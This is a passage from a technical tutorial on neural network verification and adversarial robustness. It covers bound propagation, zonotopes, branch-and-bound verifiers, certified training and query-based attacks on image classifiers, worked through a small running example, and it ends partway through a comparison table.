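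α-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent. At α = 0, the input that minimises the formula is x₁ = 1, and there the formula rises by 1 for each unit of α. A step of 0.25 raises the lower limit from −0.25 to 0, and a second step raises it to 0.25. A real network has at least one such slope for every unit that may be on or off, and backpropagation computes all their gradients together. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won this year's international competition, optimises the limits on the hidden layers jointly with the final limit, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

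PGD uses gradients to adjust the input and lower the margin, while α-CROWN uses them to adjust the slopes and raise the lower limit on the margin. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid limit, so stopping α-CROWN too early only makes the limit looser than necessary.

Better slopes do not help in the running example. Both hidden units lower the margin, so the calculation uses only their upper lines, which have no free slope.

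### Zonotopes and star sets

Some verifiers carry a geometric shape forward through the network instead of substituting backwards. One such shape, the *zonotope*, consists of a centre plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. All the units in a layer share these numbers, so the shape records how the units depend on one another. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses zonotopes to certify the fairness of language models. Its verifier represents the allowed inputs as a zonotope, encloses the output of each layer in a new one, and checks whether the last zonotope overlaps the set of unacceptable outputs.

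With multipliers e₁ and e₂ for the two inputs of the running example, the hidden units receive e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂. Their sum is 2e₁, but interval bounds would give it a range of −4 to 4. Linear layers transform a zonotope without loss, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains, but a ReLU that may be on or off needs an enclosure. For a hidden unit with input z, the ReLU output lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1, so the verifier writes it as z/2 + 1/2 + e/2, where e is a new multiplier for each unit (e₃ and e₄). The margin becomes 1.5 − e₁ − e₃/2 − e₄/2, and its lower limit is again −0.5.

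Every such ReLU adds a direction to the zonotope, so the number of directions grows as the zonotope passes through a network. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that tools drop some directions by projection to stay fast. It credits Gehr and colleagues with first using zonotopes on neural networks, in 2018.

A zonotope is always symmetric about its centre, so it cannot represent a triangle, for example. A *star set* can, because any set of linear inequalities can constrain its multipliers. This lets it represent the effect of a ReLU exactly, by splitting the region into the part where the unit is on and the part where it is off. However, the verifier has to solve linear programs to find the limits, and the number of pieces can double with every unit. NNV, a verifier that Ladner and colleagues describe, offers both exact and approximate analysis with star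 sets. When an exact analysis finds that a property is false, NNV can construct the complete set of counterexamples.

### The convex relaxation barrier

No other choice of lines would improve the −0.5. On the range from −2 to 2, the ReLU and its upper line enclose a triangle, which is the smallest convex region containing the ReLU's graph. Any method that replaces each ReLU separately with a convex region must include that triangle, so it cannot do better than −0.5 here, however much computation it uses. Hadi Salman and colleagues called this limit the *convex relaxation barrier* in 2019.

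*Multi-neuron relaxations* get past the barrier by limiting several units together. In the example, adding the two upper lines limits the sum of the hidden outputs to 2 + x₁, but the sum never exceeds 1 + x₁. The sum is convex and equals 1 + x₁ at all four corners of the square, so it cannot exceed 1 + x₁ anywhere inside. With this joint limit, m(x) ≥ 1.5 − x₁, which is at least 0.5, the true minimum, and this proves the network robust.

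A large network has far too many groups of neurons to treat them all this way. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute joint limits for only a small set of neurons and use lines to bound each of the others separately. They choose the set with rules that other verifiers use to decide which neuron to split into cases, since those rules already identify neurons whose limits are too loose. They added the method to the verifier Marabou and tested it on fully connected networks that recognise handwritten digits. With the method, Marabou solved 49 percent more robustness queries than it did alone, and its running time fell by 17 percent.

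Relaxations can also include products of neuron values, which leads to *semidefinite programs*. These capture more dependence between neurons than linear bounds do, but take much more computation to solve. *(DNN)²* (Rosen, 2026) also requires certain products to be non-negative. Its bounds were consistently tighter than those of the standard semidefinite method and often exact. Standard solvers cannot handle this version at practical sizes, so the method splits the large matrix into smaller factors and then checks that the solution is the global optimum.

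The usual remedy for loose bounds is to split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. The competition results indicate how much bound propagation can prove without splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, runs only PGD, CROWN and α-CROWN, in that order. It proved 544 properties in the main track, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, which also splits cases and adds constraints on several neurons together. The gap was much smaller for counterexamples, with SuperSimple finding 1,007 and α,β-CROWN 1,182. The comparison somewhat understates what bound propagation can prove, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and the designers of at least three benchmarks had removed properties that CROWN could easily prove.

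### Certified training

The limits depend on the weights, so a designer can train a network to have tight limits. *Certified training* computes the loss from the worst scores that bound propagation allows anywhere in the region around a training image. Reducing this loss raises the proved lower limit on the margin. Adversarial training, by contrast, raises the margin only at the points an attack found.

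Designers often use intervals for this because training has to recompute the limits at every step, and intervals take little computation. An interval's radius grows with the absolute values of the weights, so training favours small weights and discourages units whose effects cancel. Suppose training replaced the running example with a network with one hidden unit and margin 2.5 − ReLU(2x₁). The smallest margin is still 0.5, and intervals can now prove this because the unit's output is at most 2. But the new network does not use x₂. If x₂ carried information about the class, the network would classify unaltered inputs less accurately.

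The loss of accuracy can be severe. The RobustBench network with a proved robust accuracy at 8/255 classifies fewer than half of unaltered images correctly. A smaller ε gives smaller radii from the start, so it should constrain the weights less.

Designers can soften the trade-off by mixing losses. MTL-IBP, for example, combines the loss on adversarial examples with the loss from interval bounds. The resulting networks can still be hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of 60 robustness properties from six networks trained with MTL-IBP. When the organisers assembled the set, α,β-CROWN had reached no verdict on 18 of the properties within 1,000 seconds.

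Certified training has had less success with text. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* tested it as a defence against synonym substitution. The researchers ended that line of work after the trained models failed four criteria they had set in advance.

### How far bounds reach on transformers

A transformer, the design behind today's language models, represents a text as a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. Its *attention* layers update each vector with a weighted average of information from the others. To compute the weights, a layer takes dot products between vectors and applies a function called softmax, which turns the dot products into positive numbers that add up to 1.

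Attention is harder to bound than a ReLU because it multiplies quantities that both vary. If x and y each lie between −1 and 1, a valid linear lower bound on their product is xy ≥ −x − y − 1. When both are zero, the product is 0 but the bound is −1. A dot product adds up many such errors, and softmax then applies an exponential to the result. Softmax also makes every weight depend on all the dot products, so a loose bound on one dot product affects the bounds on all the weights.

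*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) extended linear bounds to attention by bounding the exponentials, then their sum, and then the products of weights and vectors. To save computation, the method substitutes backwards only as far as the nearest earlier attention layer, then uses bounds already expressed in terms of the input.

The vision transformers in the 2026 competition are still very small, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters in two or three layers. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with a simpler one. The task is to prove that the network's classification of a CIFAR-10 image stays the same when every colour value changes by up to 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit for attacks. Another benchmark contains image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters, some of which include vision transformers, but only five inputs vary. The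 number of parameters alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty.

Several research groups are working on language models. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) handles only encoders, which read text but do not generate it. ZonoGPT, by Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen (2026), is a step towards verifying large GPT models, which generate text. Duong and Nguyen also develop NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition's main track. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses zonotopes to bound language models one block of layers at a time, taking about 1.4 minutes per block for each sample. Its models include GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters.

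*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends certification from single blocks to GPT-2's final output. The method aims to prove that the model's most likely next token stays the same for every input within a given radius, which means comparing it with every other token in the 50,257-token vocabulary. Fully bounding that many scores would be intractable, so the method uses a zonotope for a limited number of them and a cruder limit on how fast scores can change for the rest. At a radius of 0.002, it certified 20 of 50 samples.

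These certificates are weaker than a proof because the method multiplies the cruder limit by a safety factor that the researchers chose by testing. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54 percent, but some certificates appear to be wrong. With a factor of 2, the researchers found no false certificates in 150 tests on GPT-2 or in 300 on BERT-tiny, a 4.4-million-parameter model that classified the sentiment of eight-token texts.

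## Splitting into cases to get an exact answer

With c = 2.5 the running example is robust, but CROWN's lower limit of −0.5 does not prove it. The limit is loose because one straight line has to cover both states of each hidden neuron, on and off. A verifier can instead treat the two states as separate cases and bound the margin in each. For a ReLU network this eventually gives an exact answer, but every additional neuron can double the number of cases.

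### How many cases there are

A ReLU returns its input when it is on and zero when it is off, so it is linear once its state is fixed. Fixing the state of every ReLU turns the whole network into a single linear formula. Each state also puts a linear constraint on the inputs, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. Finding the smallest margin in one case is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

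In the running example, the cases are the four triangles between the square's diagonals.

| Unit receiving x₁ + x₂ | Unit receiving x₁ − x₂ | Margin | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| On | Off | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 |
| Off | On | 2.5 − x₁ + x₂ | 0.5 |
| On | On | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 |

A network with N ReLUs has up to 2ᴺ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. ACAS Xu, a common test for verifiers, is a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which gives about 10⁹⁰ combinations. At most about 10³⁸ of these can occur, because each network has only five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs, but that is still far too many to check one by one.

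The number of neurons that need splitting depends on how the network is written as well as on what it computes. A ReLU that is always on returns its input z, which equals t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) for any number t. If t lies within the range of z, using this expression replaces a neuron that needs no splitting with two that do. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark, Relusplitter, that makes networks harder to verify in this general way without changing their outputs.

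### NP-completeness

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an exact verifier that they tested on ACAS Xu. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, solves the linear part of the problem, and then repairs any ReLU whose output is wrong for its input. It splits a ReLU into cases only when repeated repairs fail.

The Reluplex paper also proves that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is *NP-complete*. A problem is in NP if anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, which is true of counterexamples. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP.

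One can show this by translating logic formulas into networks. Suppose a formula requires "A or B or not C", where each letter is 1 for true or 0 for false. The requirement fails only if A and B are 0 and C is 1, so ReLU(C − A − B) is 1 if it fails and 0 if it holds. Adding up one such unit per requirement counts the failures. A second total adds up a term for each input, such as ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1) for A, which is zero when A is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Any input that makes both totals zero solves the formula. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of 100 networks built on this principle, half of them from formulas with no solution.

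No verifier can therefore be both exact and fast on every network unless all problems in NP have fast solutions, which most computer scientists doubt. This limit applies to the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier. In *Learning to Split*, Swisa and Katz (2025) resolved 2,848 of 2,970 local robustness queries on an ACAS Xu network, each within an hour on a single processor. NP-completeness also doesn't limit incomplete verifiers. Interval bounds, for example, are fast on any network but may not determine whether it is robust.

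A proof of robustness can also be much harder to check than a counterexample, because it may be a list of exponentially many cases.

### The mixed-integer encoding

An analyst can leave the case analysis to general-purpose optimisation software by writing the network as a *mixed-integer program*, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input z between ℓ and u, where ℓ is negative and u positive, and output y, the encoding adds a variable a that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Four constraints link them:

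y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − ℓ(1 − a).

If a is 1, the second and fourth constraints force y to equal z. If a is 0, the first and third force y to be zero.

The software starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. The constraints then allow exactly the triangle between the ReLU and its upper line, so the first lower limit in the running example is again −0.5. Requiring a to be 0 or 1 splits the problem into the two cases. Tighter values of ℓ and u make the triangle smaller, so α,β-CROWN computes them with α-CROWN before using this encoding on smaller networks. Fukuda and colleagues note that the approach does not scale to large networks.

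### Branch and bound

Most modern verifiers manage the cases themselves and use bound propagation, which is faster but less precise than a linear program, to examine each one. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, set out the standard procedure:

1. Compute a lower limit on the margin for the current case, and find the input at which the limiting formula is smallest.
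2. If the limit is above zero, the case is proved, so drop it.
3. Otherwise, run the network on that input. If the margin is zero or less, report a counterexample and stop.
4. If it is not a counterexample, choose a neuron that may still be on or off and split the case in two.
5. Add the matching constraint to each new case and return to step 1.

If no cases remain, the verifier has proved the property.

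In the running example, the first limiting formula is 0.5 − x₁, which falls to −0.5 on the edge x₁ = 1. The network's actual margin at (1, 0) is 0.5, so the negative value there is a false alarm, and the verifier splits the first neuron, which receives x₁ + x₂. If that neuron is off, only the second one lowers the margin, and its output is at most 2. The margin is then at least 0.5, which proves this case.

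If the first neuron is on, its output is exactly x₁ + x₂. The second neuron still needs its upper line, so the formula is 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. This reaches −0.5 at (1, 1), where the actual margin is again 0.5, so the verifier splits the second neuron. If that neuron is off, the margin is 2.5 − x₁ − x₂, and if it is on, the margin is 2.5 − 2x₁. Both are at least 0.5, which completes the proof. The search tree has three leaves, each with a lower limit of 0.5, although the network has four combinations of states.

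With c = 1.5 the procedure needs no splits. The first limit is −1.5 on the same edge, and running the network at (1, 0) gives −0.5, a real counterexample.

Every limit in the example held over the whole square, so the verifier never had to use the constraint that x₁ + x₂ was positive or negative. Usually a verifier does need such constraints. For example, the one-input network from the previous section has margin 0.25 + ReLU(x₁) − x₁/2, with x₁ between −1 and 1. If the neuron is on, the margin is 0.25 + x₁/2. Over the whole range, this expression falls to −0.25 at x₁ = −1, but the neuron is off there, so that input belongs to the other case.

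β-CROWN, which Shiqi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, builds the constraint into the formula. In a case where a neuron's input z is at least zero, it subtracts βz, where β is a number of at least zero. Since βz cannot be negative in that case, the new formula is still a valid lower limit. In the one-input network, subtracting βx₁ gives 0.25 + (0.5 − β)x₁, and β = 0.5 raises the limit to 0.25, the true minimum. Where z is at most zero, β-CROWN adds βz instead, and here β = 0.5 again gives 0.25. A larger network has one β for every neuron the verifier has split. Gradient ascent adjusts them together with the slopes α.

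Branch and bound is sound because the two sides of a split cover every input and the verifier drops a case only when a valid limit proves it safe. It is complete for ReLU networks because, once every neuron has been split, each remaining case is a linear program. Networks with smooth activation functions lack this guarantee. Splitting the range of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, lets the verifier bound it with tighter lines but never makes it linear.

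### Choosing the neuron

A good split on one neuron can also determine whether others are on or off. Swisa and Katz give an example with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, where two hidden units receive 2x₁ and x₁ − x₂. If the first unit is off, x₁ is at most zero. Since x₂ is never negative, x₁ − x₂ is also at most zero, so the second unit must be off and that case needs no further splitting.

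Verifiers normally choose which neuron to split by a fixed rule. Polarity picks a neuron whose range is balanced around zero, while BaBSR estimates how much each split would tighten the limit on the margin. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) makes a shortlist with BaBSR's scores, then tries each candidate and recomputes the limits.

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, extend the trial to two levels of splits. In Marabou, they score a split that decides *a* other neurons on one side and *b* on the other as *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). A split that decides five neurons on each side scores about 2.3, while one that decides nine and one scores about 0.8. The score favours balanced splits because a lopsided split leaves one side almost as hard as before. They use lookahead only near the top of the tree, where a bad choice adds work to every case below.

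On one hard problem, lookahead took 7 seconds and cut the total time from 538 seconds to 66. On an easy problem, it raised the total time from 0.2 seconds to 2.5. Marabou's results improved most on a set of properties about activation patterns, where it solved 47 instead of 30, but changed little on several digit-recognition networks. In α,β-CROWN, lookahead solved 413 robust instances that needed splitting, compared with 411 for FSB, and average speed-ups ranged from 15 to 24 percent depending on the network.

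Trial splits can also yield facts about the whole case being split. For example, a neuron that is on in both halves is on throughout the case. Davis and colleagues use this deduction in Marabou but call it unsound for α,β-CROWN, whose limits can get looser after a split. Looser limits should make the deduction less useful but not false, since a limit that holds in both halves holds in the whole case.

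A verifier can split the range of an input instead of splitting a neuron. In the running example, cutting the square at x₂ = 0 and redrawing the lines raises the limit only from −0.5 to about −0.17 in each half. Splitting inputs works best when the network has few of them. The verifier PyRAT splits inputs on small problems but splits neurons on larger ReLU networks.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that saves time by splitting several neurons at once. Limits nearly always rise as a verifier goes down a path in the tree, so it can jump ahead to a proved case and then search backwards for the first proved case on that path. If the first is 13 levels below the root, checking depths 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and then repeatedly halving the gap between 8 and 16 takes eight checks instead of 13. The method reduced average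 running time by 17 to 30 percent across five networks. It is unlikely to save much more than half the running time, because a proof needs a valid limit at every leaf and a tree with n leaves has only n − 1 other nodes to skip.

### Choosing which case to examine next

The basic procedure examines cases in the order it created them. If the network is robust, the order hardly matters, since the verifier has to prove every leaf anyway. If there is a counterexample, the verifier can stop as soon as it finds one, so starting with the cases that look most likely to contain one saves time.

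Fukuda and colleagues give each unproved case the score

λ · (neurons fixed / all neurons) + (1 − λ) · (lower limit / lowest limit).

A negative limit is stronger evidence of a counterexample after many splits, because the verifier has approximated fewer neurons, and a limit far below zero leaves more room for a counterexample. With λ set to 0.5, fixing 50 of the thousands of neurons in the CIFAR-10 networks adds only about 0.005 to the score, while the limit can add up to 0.5. In practice, the limit therefore determines most choices.

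The score only estimates where a counterexample might be, so the verifier, ABONN, explores the tree with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) and sometimes returns to branches it has explored less. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, it resolved 248 of 336 CIFAR-10 properties, compared with 76 for the basic order and 110 for α,β-CROWN. On 216 properties of simpler digit-recognition networks, it resolved 149, five fewer than the basic order.

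Zhang and colleagues use the same score in Oliva. Its greedy version always follows the higher-scoring branch. Another version is based on *simulated annealing*, which makes many random moves at first and fewer as a "temperature" falls. The greedy version resolved 539 of 690 properties and the annealing version 510. The basic order resolved 276, and NeuralSAT, the best of the existing verifiers they tested, resolved 343. The greedy version's median speed-up over the basic order was 2.2, but individual results ranged from 81 times faster to about 50 times slower.

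These comparisons probably overstate the benefit of the new orders. Both teams used eight-core processors, while α,β-CROWN is designed for GPUs. Verifiers also often run an attack before splitting, as α,β-CROWN did in the tests by Davis and colleagues. Searching for counterexamples first can then help only with those the attack misses.

Some attacks use the same tree to find such counterexamples. Huan Zhang and colleagues' BaB-Attack, from 2022, keeps a small number of cases with low limits and discards the rest, so it can find counterexamples but can't prove that none exist. In the running example with c = 1.5, PGD gets stuck if it starts in the left triangle, where the margin is flat. A search over cases can go directly to the one where both neurons are on. The margin there is 1.5 − 2x₁, which falls to −0.5 at x₁ = 1, giving a counterexample.

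### Learning how to split

Analysts often put many similar queries to the same network, and a verifier can learn from the earlier ones. Swisa and Katz treat splitting as an MDP and train a policy to replace Marabou's fixed rules:

- The state describes the current case, including each neuron's range, its scores under the fixed rules, the depth in the tree and the number of splits so far.
- An action selects an undecided neuron and which of its two states to explore first.
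- The transition is Marabou's own work of adding the constraint and tightening the limits.
- The reward is a penalty that arrives once the verifier has finished everything below a split. It equals the number of splits made there divided by the largest number possible.

In the running example, the first split led to two splits in total out of a possible three, so its penalty would be 2/3. In a larger network with 100 undecided neurons, even a million splits give a penalty of only about 10⁻²⁴, so the penalty hardly distinguishes a good choice from a bad one near the top of the tree. This may help explain why training from scratch brought no gains. Swisa and Katz instead had the policy first imitate the fixed rules and then improve by trial and error.

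They trained one policy for ACAS Xu's safety properties and another for local robustness, using about 5 percent of the queries. The table shows the results, with each timeout counted as an hour.

| Splitting rule | Safety: timeouts out of 170 | Safety: average seconds | Robustness: timeouts out of 2,970 | Robustness: average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 23 | 693 | 122 | 328 |
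| Polarity | 27 | 771 | 144 | 349 |
| BaBSR | 25 | 776 | 176 | 377 |
| Pseudo-Impact | 63 | 1,347 | 563 | 750 |

The policies took 10 percent less time than Polarity, the fastest fixed rule, on safety queries and 6 percent less on robustness queries. They needed 5 to 6 percent more solver iterations, so the gain came from quicker iterations. Each policy took about two hours to train, and the robustness policy saved about 17 hours over Polarity. Both policies worked on queries similar to those in their training, and Swisa and Katz leave transfer to other networks for future work.

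A badly trained policy can waste time and may cause the verifier to time out on a provable property, but it cannot make a proof wrong. It only chooses which neuron to split and which side to explore first. The two sides cover every input regardless of the choice, and the verifier still needs a valid lower bound to drop a case. A learned model that chose which cases to drop could make a proof wrong.

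*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses results from earlier queries without training a policy. The verifier records combinations of neuron states that proved impossible and skips them in related queries. This is safe when the new query's region lies inside the old one, because if no input in the old region can produce a combination, no input in part of that region can either.

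### The cost of an exact answer

A complete verifier can run out of time even on networks trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers with certified training, each tested on 10,000 images. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of the 60,000 properties unresolved. Those runs alone took about 35 days of computing time. The table gives percentages of test images. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

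| Images and ε | Network | Correct when unaltered | Proved robust | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

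The CIFAR-10 networks trained for the larger limit have far fewer timeouts, probably because that training makes their bounds tighter. As usual, it also lowers their accuracy.

Timeouts can also make it unclear which of two networks is more robust. At 2/255, the standard CIFAR-10 network is proved robust on 66.04 percent of images and the wide one on 60.28 percent. Because some images are unresolved, the true robust accuracy could be as high as 72.62 percent for the standard network and 74.61 percent for the wide one, so the wide network could be the more robust.

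## Attacking through queries alone

A query attack uses only the network's outputs. The number of queries it needs depends largely on whether the network returns scores or only labels. An analyst who cannot query the network can still attack a similar one and hope that the result also fools the target.

The crudest method is to guess allowed inputs uniformly at random. In the running example with c = 1.5, each guess is a counterexample with probability 9/64, so finding one takes about seven queries on average. Guessing works far worse on images. Suppose the margin near a photograph with 3,072 values is linear, with a slope of the same size g along every value. The best allowed change lowers the margin by 3,072εg. In a random change, most of the effects cancel, so the margin typically moves by only about 32εg, up or down. Query attacks therefore use the answers to earlier queries to choose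 the next input.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, measured the slopes one at a time. Their attack raises one input value by a small step h, lowers it by h, and compares the two results:

slope along xᵢ ≈ [m(x + heᵢ) − m(x − heᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ is a change of 1 in input i alone. At (0.5, 0) with h = 0.1, the margin is 0.3 on the right and 0.7 on the left, so the slope along x₁ is −2, the same value that backpropagation gives. Along x₂ both margins are 0.5 and the slope is 0.

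This takes two queries per input value, or 6,144 for one gradient of a 3,072-value image. For Inception-v3, an image classifier with 268,203 input values, Chen and colleagues count 536,406 queries, which would take about three hours at 20 milliseconds each. ZOO therefore measures only a few slopes at a time, changes those values immediately, and moves on to others, without ever computing a whole gradient. On large images, it starts with a low-resolution change, refines it later, and prioritises the pixels that seem to matter most. With these estimates in place of true gradients, the Carlini–Wagner attack was about as successful as the white-box original.

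Another way to save queries is to change all the inputs together in random directions. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues used *natural evolution strategies* (NES), which lower the average margin over a cloud of random points around x instead of the margin at x itself. Queries alone are enough to estimate the gradient of that average. A common version of the estimate, with k random directions u₁ to uₖ and a step size μ, is

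ĝ = (1/k) Σ [m(x + μuⱼ) − m(x)] uⱼ / μ.

Each term is the slope along one direction multiplied by that direction. At (0.5, 0), the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have slope −2, so they contribute (−2, −2) and (−2, 2). Their average is (−2, 0), the true gradient.

With 100 random directions and 3,072 input values, the estimate is typically about 80 degrees from the true gradient. For small steps, the angle stays below 90 degrees because the dot product of the estimate and the true gradient is an average of squares, which is positive. Measuring the slopes for 100 randomly chosen input values one at a time would give a similar error if all the slopes were about the same size. The method saves queries mainly by accepting a rough gradient, so an attack can take many rough steps with the queries needed for one exact step.

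Estimated gradients partly share PGD's weakness in flat regions. At the centre of the running example, where PGD does not move, a two-sided difference gives a slope of −1 along x₁ because one of the two queries falls on the sloping side. But at (−0.25, 0), inside the flat left triangle, the margin is 1.5 at a step of 0.1 in every direction, so the estimate is zero. A step of 0.5 extends past the flat region. The margin is then 1.0 at (0.25, 0) and 1.5 at (−0.75, 0), which gives a slope of −0.5 and moves the attack to the right. However, long steps average over the bends in the margin, so they estimate the slope at x less accurately.

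The Bandits attack, which Ilyas, Logan Engstrom and Aleksander Madry published in 2019, keeps a running guess of the gradient instead of estimating each one from scratch. At each step it tries two slightly different versions of the guess, one query each, and shifts the guess towards the version that works better. The name comes from bandit problems, in which a player learns only the payoff of the option just tried. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* explains the two regularities the attack relies on. The gradient changes little from one step to the next, so old information stays useful. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar slopes, so one number can stand for a whole block. With blocks of two by two pixels, a 3,072-value image has 768 unknown slopes.

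### Trying the corners of the allowed region

An attack on scores does not need a gradient. As in the last step of CROWN, a linear function on a box reaches its lowest value at a corner. *DeepSearch* (Zhang, Pal Chowdhury and Christakis, 2019) bases an attack on this fact. It moves each input to its upper limit in turn, then chooses the upper limit for that input if the score falls and the lower limit otherwise. On a linear network, one query per input is enough to find the exact minimum. A real network may be nearly linear within a small ε, so DeepSearch treats it as linear, moves to the predicted corner, and repeats the procedure from there.

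In the running example, two of the four corners, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are counterexamples, so guessing corners at random takes two queries on average instead of seven. DeepSearch starts with every input at its lower limit, (−1, −1), which is at the edge of the flat triangle. It then raises x₁ to 1 in a single jump, crossing the region where small steps give no information. The margin there is −0.5, so the second query finds a counterexample.

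To save queries on images, DeepSearch changes neighbouring pixels together in blocks and splits the blocks into smaller ones if the first pass fails. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with changes of up to 8/255, four-by-four blocks reduced the average number of queries from 462 to 247. The median was 196 queries, and an image has 192 such blocks across its three colour channels, so a typical attack took little more than one pass. In the same tests, DeepSearch succeeded on every image, compared with 92.6 percent for Bandits and 52.8 percent for NES.

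Square Attack replaces the orderly pass with random search. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, had noticed that successful changes under an ℓ∞ limit usually move nearly every value by the full +ε or −ε. Their attack stays at such corners throughout:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, setting each colour channel of each stripe to +ε or −ε at random.
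2. Pick a square at a random position and set each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε, again at random.
3. Query the network, and keep the change only if the margin falls.
4. Repeat with new squares, making them smaller on a fixed schedule, until the network misclassifies the image or the queries run out.

If each of the first squares covers 5 percent of a 32-by-32 image, it is seven pixels wide. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the schedule halves the area eight times, first after 10 queries and last after 8,000, when each square is a single pixel. Squares suit convolutional networks, which process an image through small square windows. Under a Euclidean limit, the allowed region has no corners, so the attack moves some of the change from one square of the image to another, keeping the total length at ε.

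The attack never estimates a slope, so a masked gradient does not mislead it. It can still miss counterexamples, and not only by chance. Suppose a network has one input between −1 and 1 and the margin |x₁ − 0.5| − 0.1. The margin is negative at 0.5 but positive at both ends of the range, so a search confined to the ends cannot find a counterexample.

### How many queries score attacks need

These attacks usually succeed against ordinary image classifiers. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* tests the attacks with at most 1,000 queries per image and changes of up to 0.05 on a 0–1 scale. On a CIFAR-10 network, Square Attack succeeded on 99.38 percent of images with an average of 112 queries, and Bandits on 98.03 percent with 186. On a network for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, Square Attack succeeded on 99.47 percent with 134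 queries, and Bandits on 87.05 percent with 252.

The number of queries needed varies widely between images. In another 2026 test, which allowed up to 10,000 queries, Square Attack needed a median of 31 queries on Inception-v3 but an average of 221. For the hardest 5 percent of images, the average was 2,779. An analyst who stops after a few hundred queries will therefore count some fragile images as robust. The starting stripes also affect the number of queries, because they work especially well on convolutional networks. In the same study, the median rose to 102 queries on a vision transformer, which has a different design.

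A defence can mask scores as well as gradients. The Gradient Confusion defence changes the scores before returning them, so that an attacker infers misleading slopes, but it keeps the winning class the same. On the CIFAR-10 network, it cut Square Attack's success rate from 99.38 to 30.71 percent. Every counterexample remained, however, because no decision had changed, and an attack that uses only labels would receive the same answers as before. It is therefore sensible for a robustness analysis to query the network without the defence.

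### Walking along the boundary with labels only

Small changes to a correctly classified image usually leave its label unchanged, so an attacker who sees only labels cannot tell which changes help. Label-only attacks therefore start with an input that the network already misclassifies and move it closer to the original image.

Boundary Attack, which Wieland Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2017, can start from random noise. Each trial combines a random sideways step, which keeps the distance to the original image the same, with a short step towards that image. The attack keeps the result if the model still misclassifies it. The decision boundary is nearly flat at small scales, so about half of the sideways steps should remain misclassified. The attack lengthens its steps if far more than half do and shortens them if far fewer do.

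HopSkipJump, which Jianbo Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses the labels to work out which way the boundary faces. In the running example, suppose it starts at the counterexample (1, 0.6) and looks for the closest counterexample in Euclidean distance.

The attack first searches the straight line between this point and the centre, halving the interval with each query, and finds the boundary at (0.75, 0.45). Next it tries small steps in random directions. Steps that increase x₁ produce the wrong class, and steps that decrease it produce the correct one. The attack averages the directions after reversing those that gave the correct class, and the result points along x₁. It then moves in that direction, say to (0.95, 0.45), and searches the line back to the centre. It meets the boundary at about (0.75, 0.36), so the distance to the centre has fallen from 0.87 to 0.83. Further rounds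 bring the point towards (0.75, 0), the nearest counterexample.

Each round needs several queries to locate the boundary and many more to estimate the direction. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), score attacks can succeed in dozens of queries where label-only attacks need thousands. Domico and colleagues compared both kinds of attack on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, allowing image changes of Euclidean length up to 0.3. The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded and, in brackets, the average number of queries in its successful attempts.

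| Attack | Access | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Scores | 53 (335) | 61 (350) | 31 (344) |
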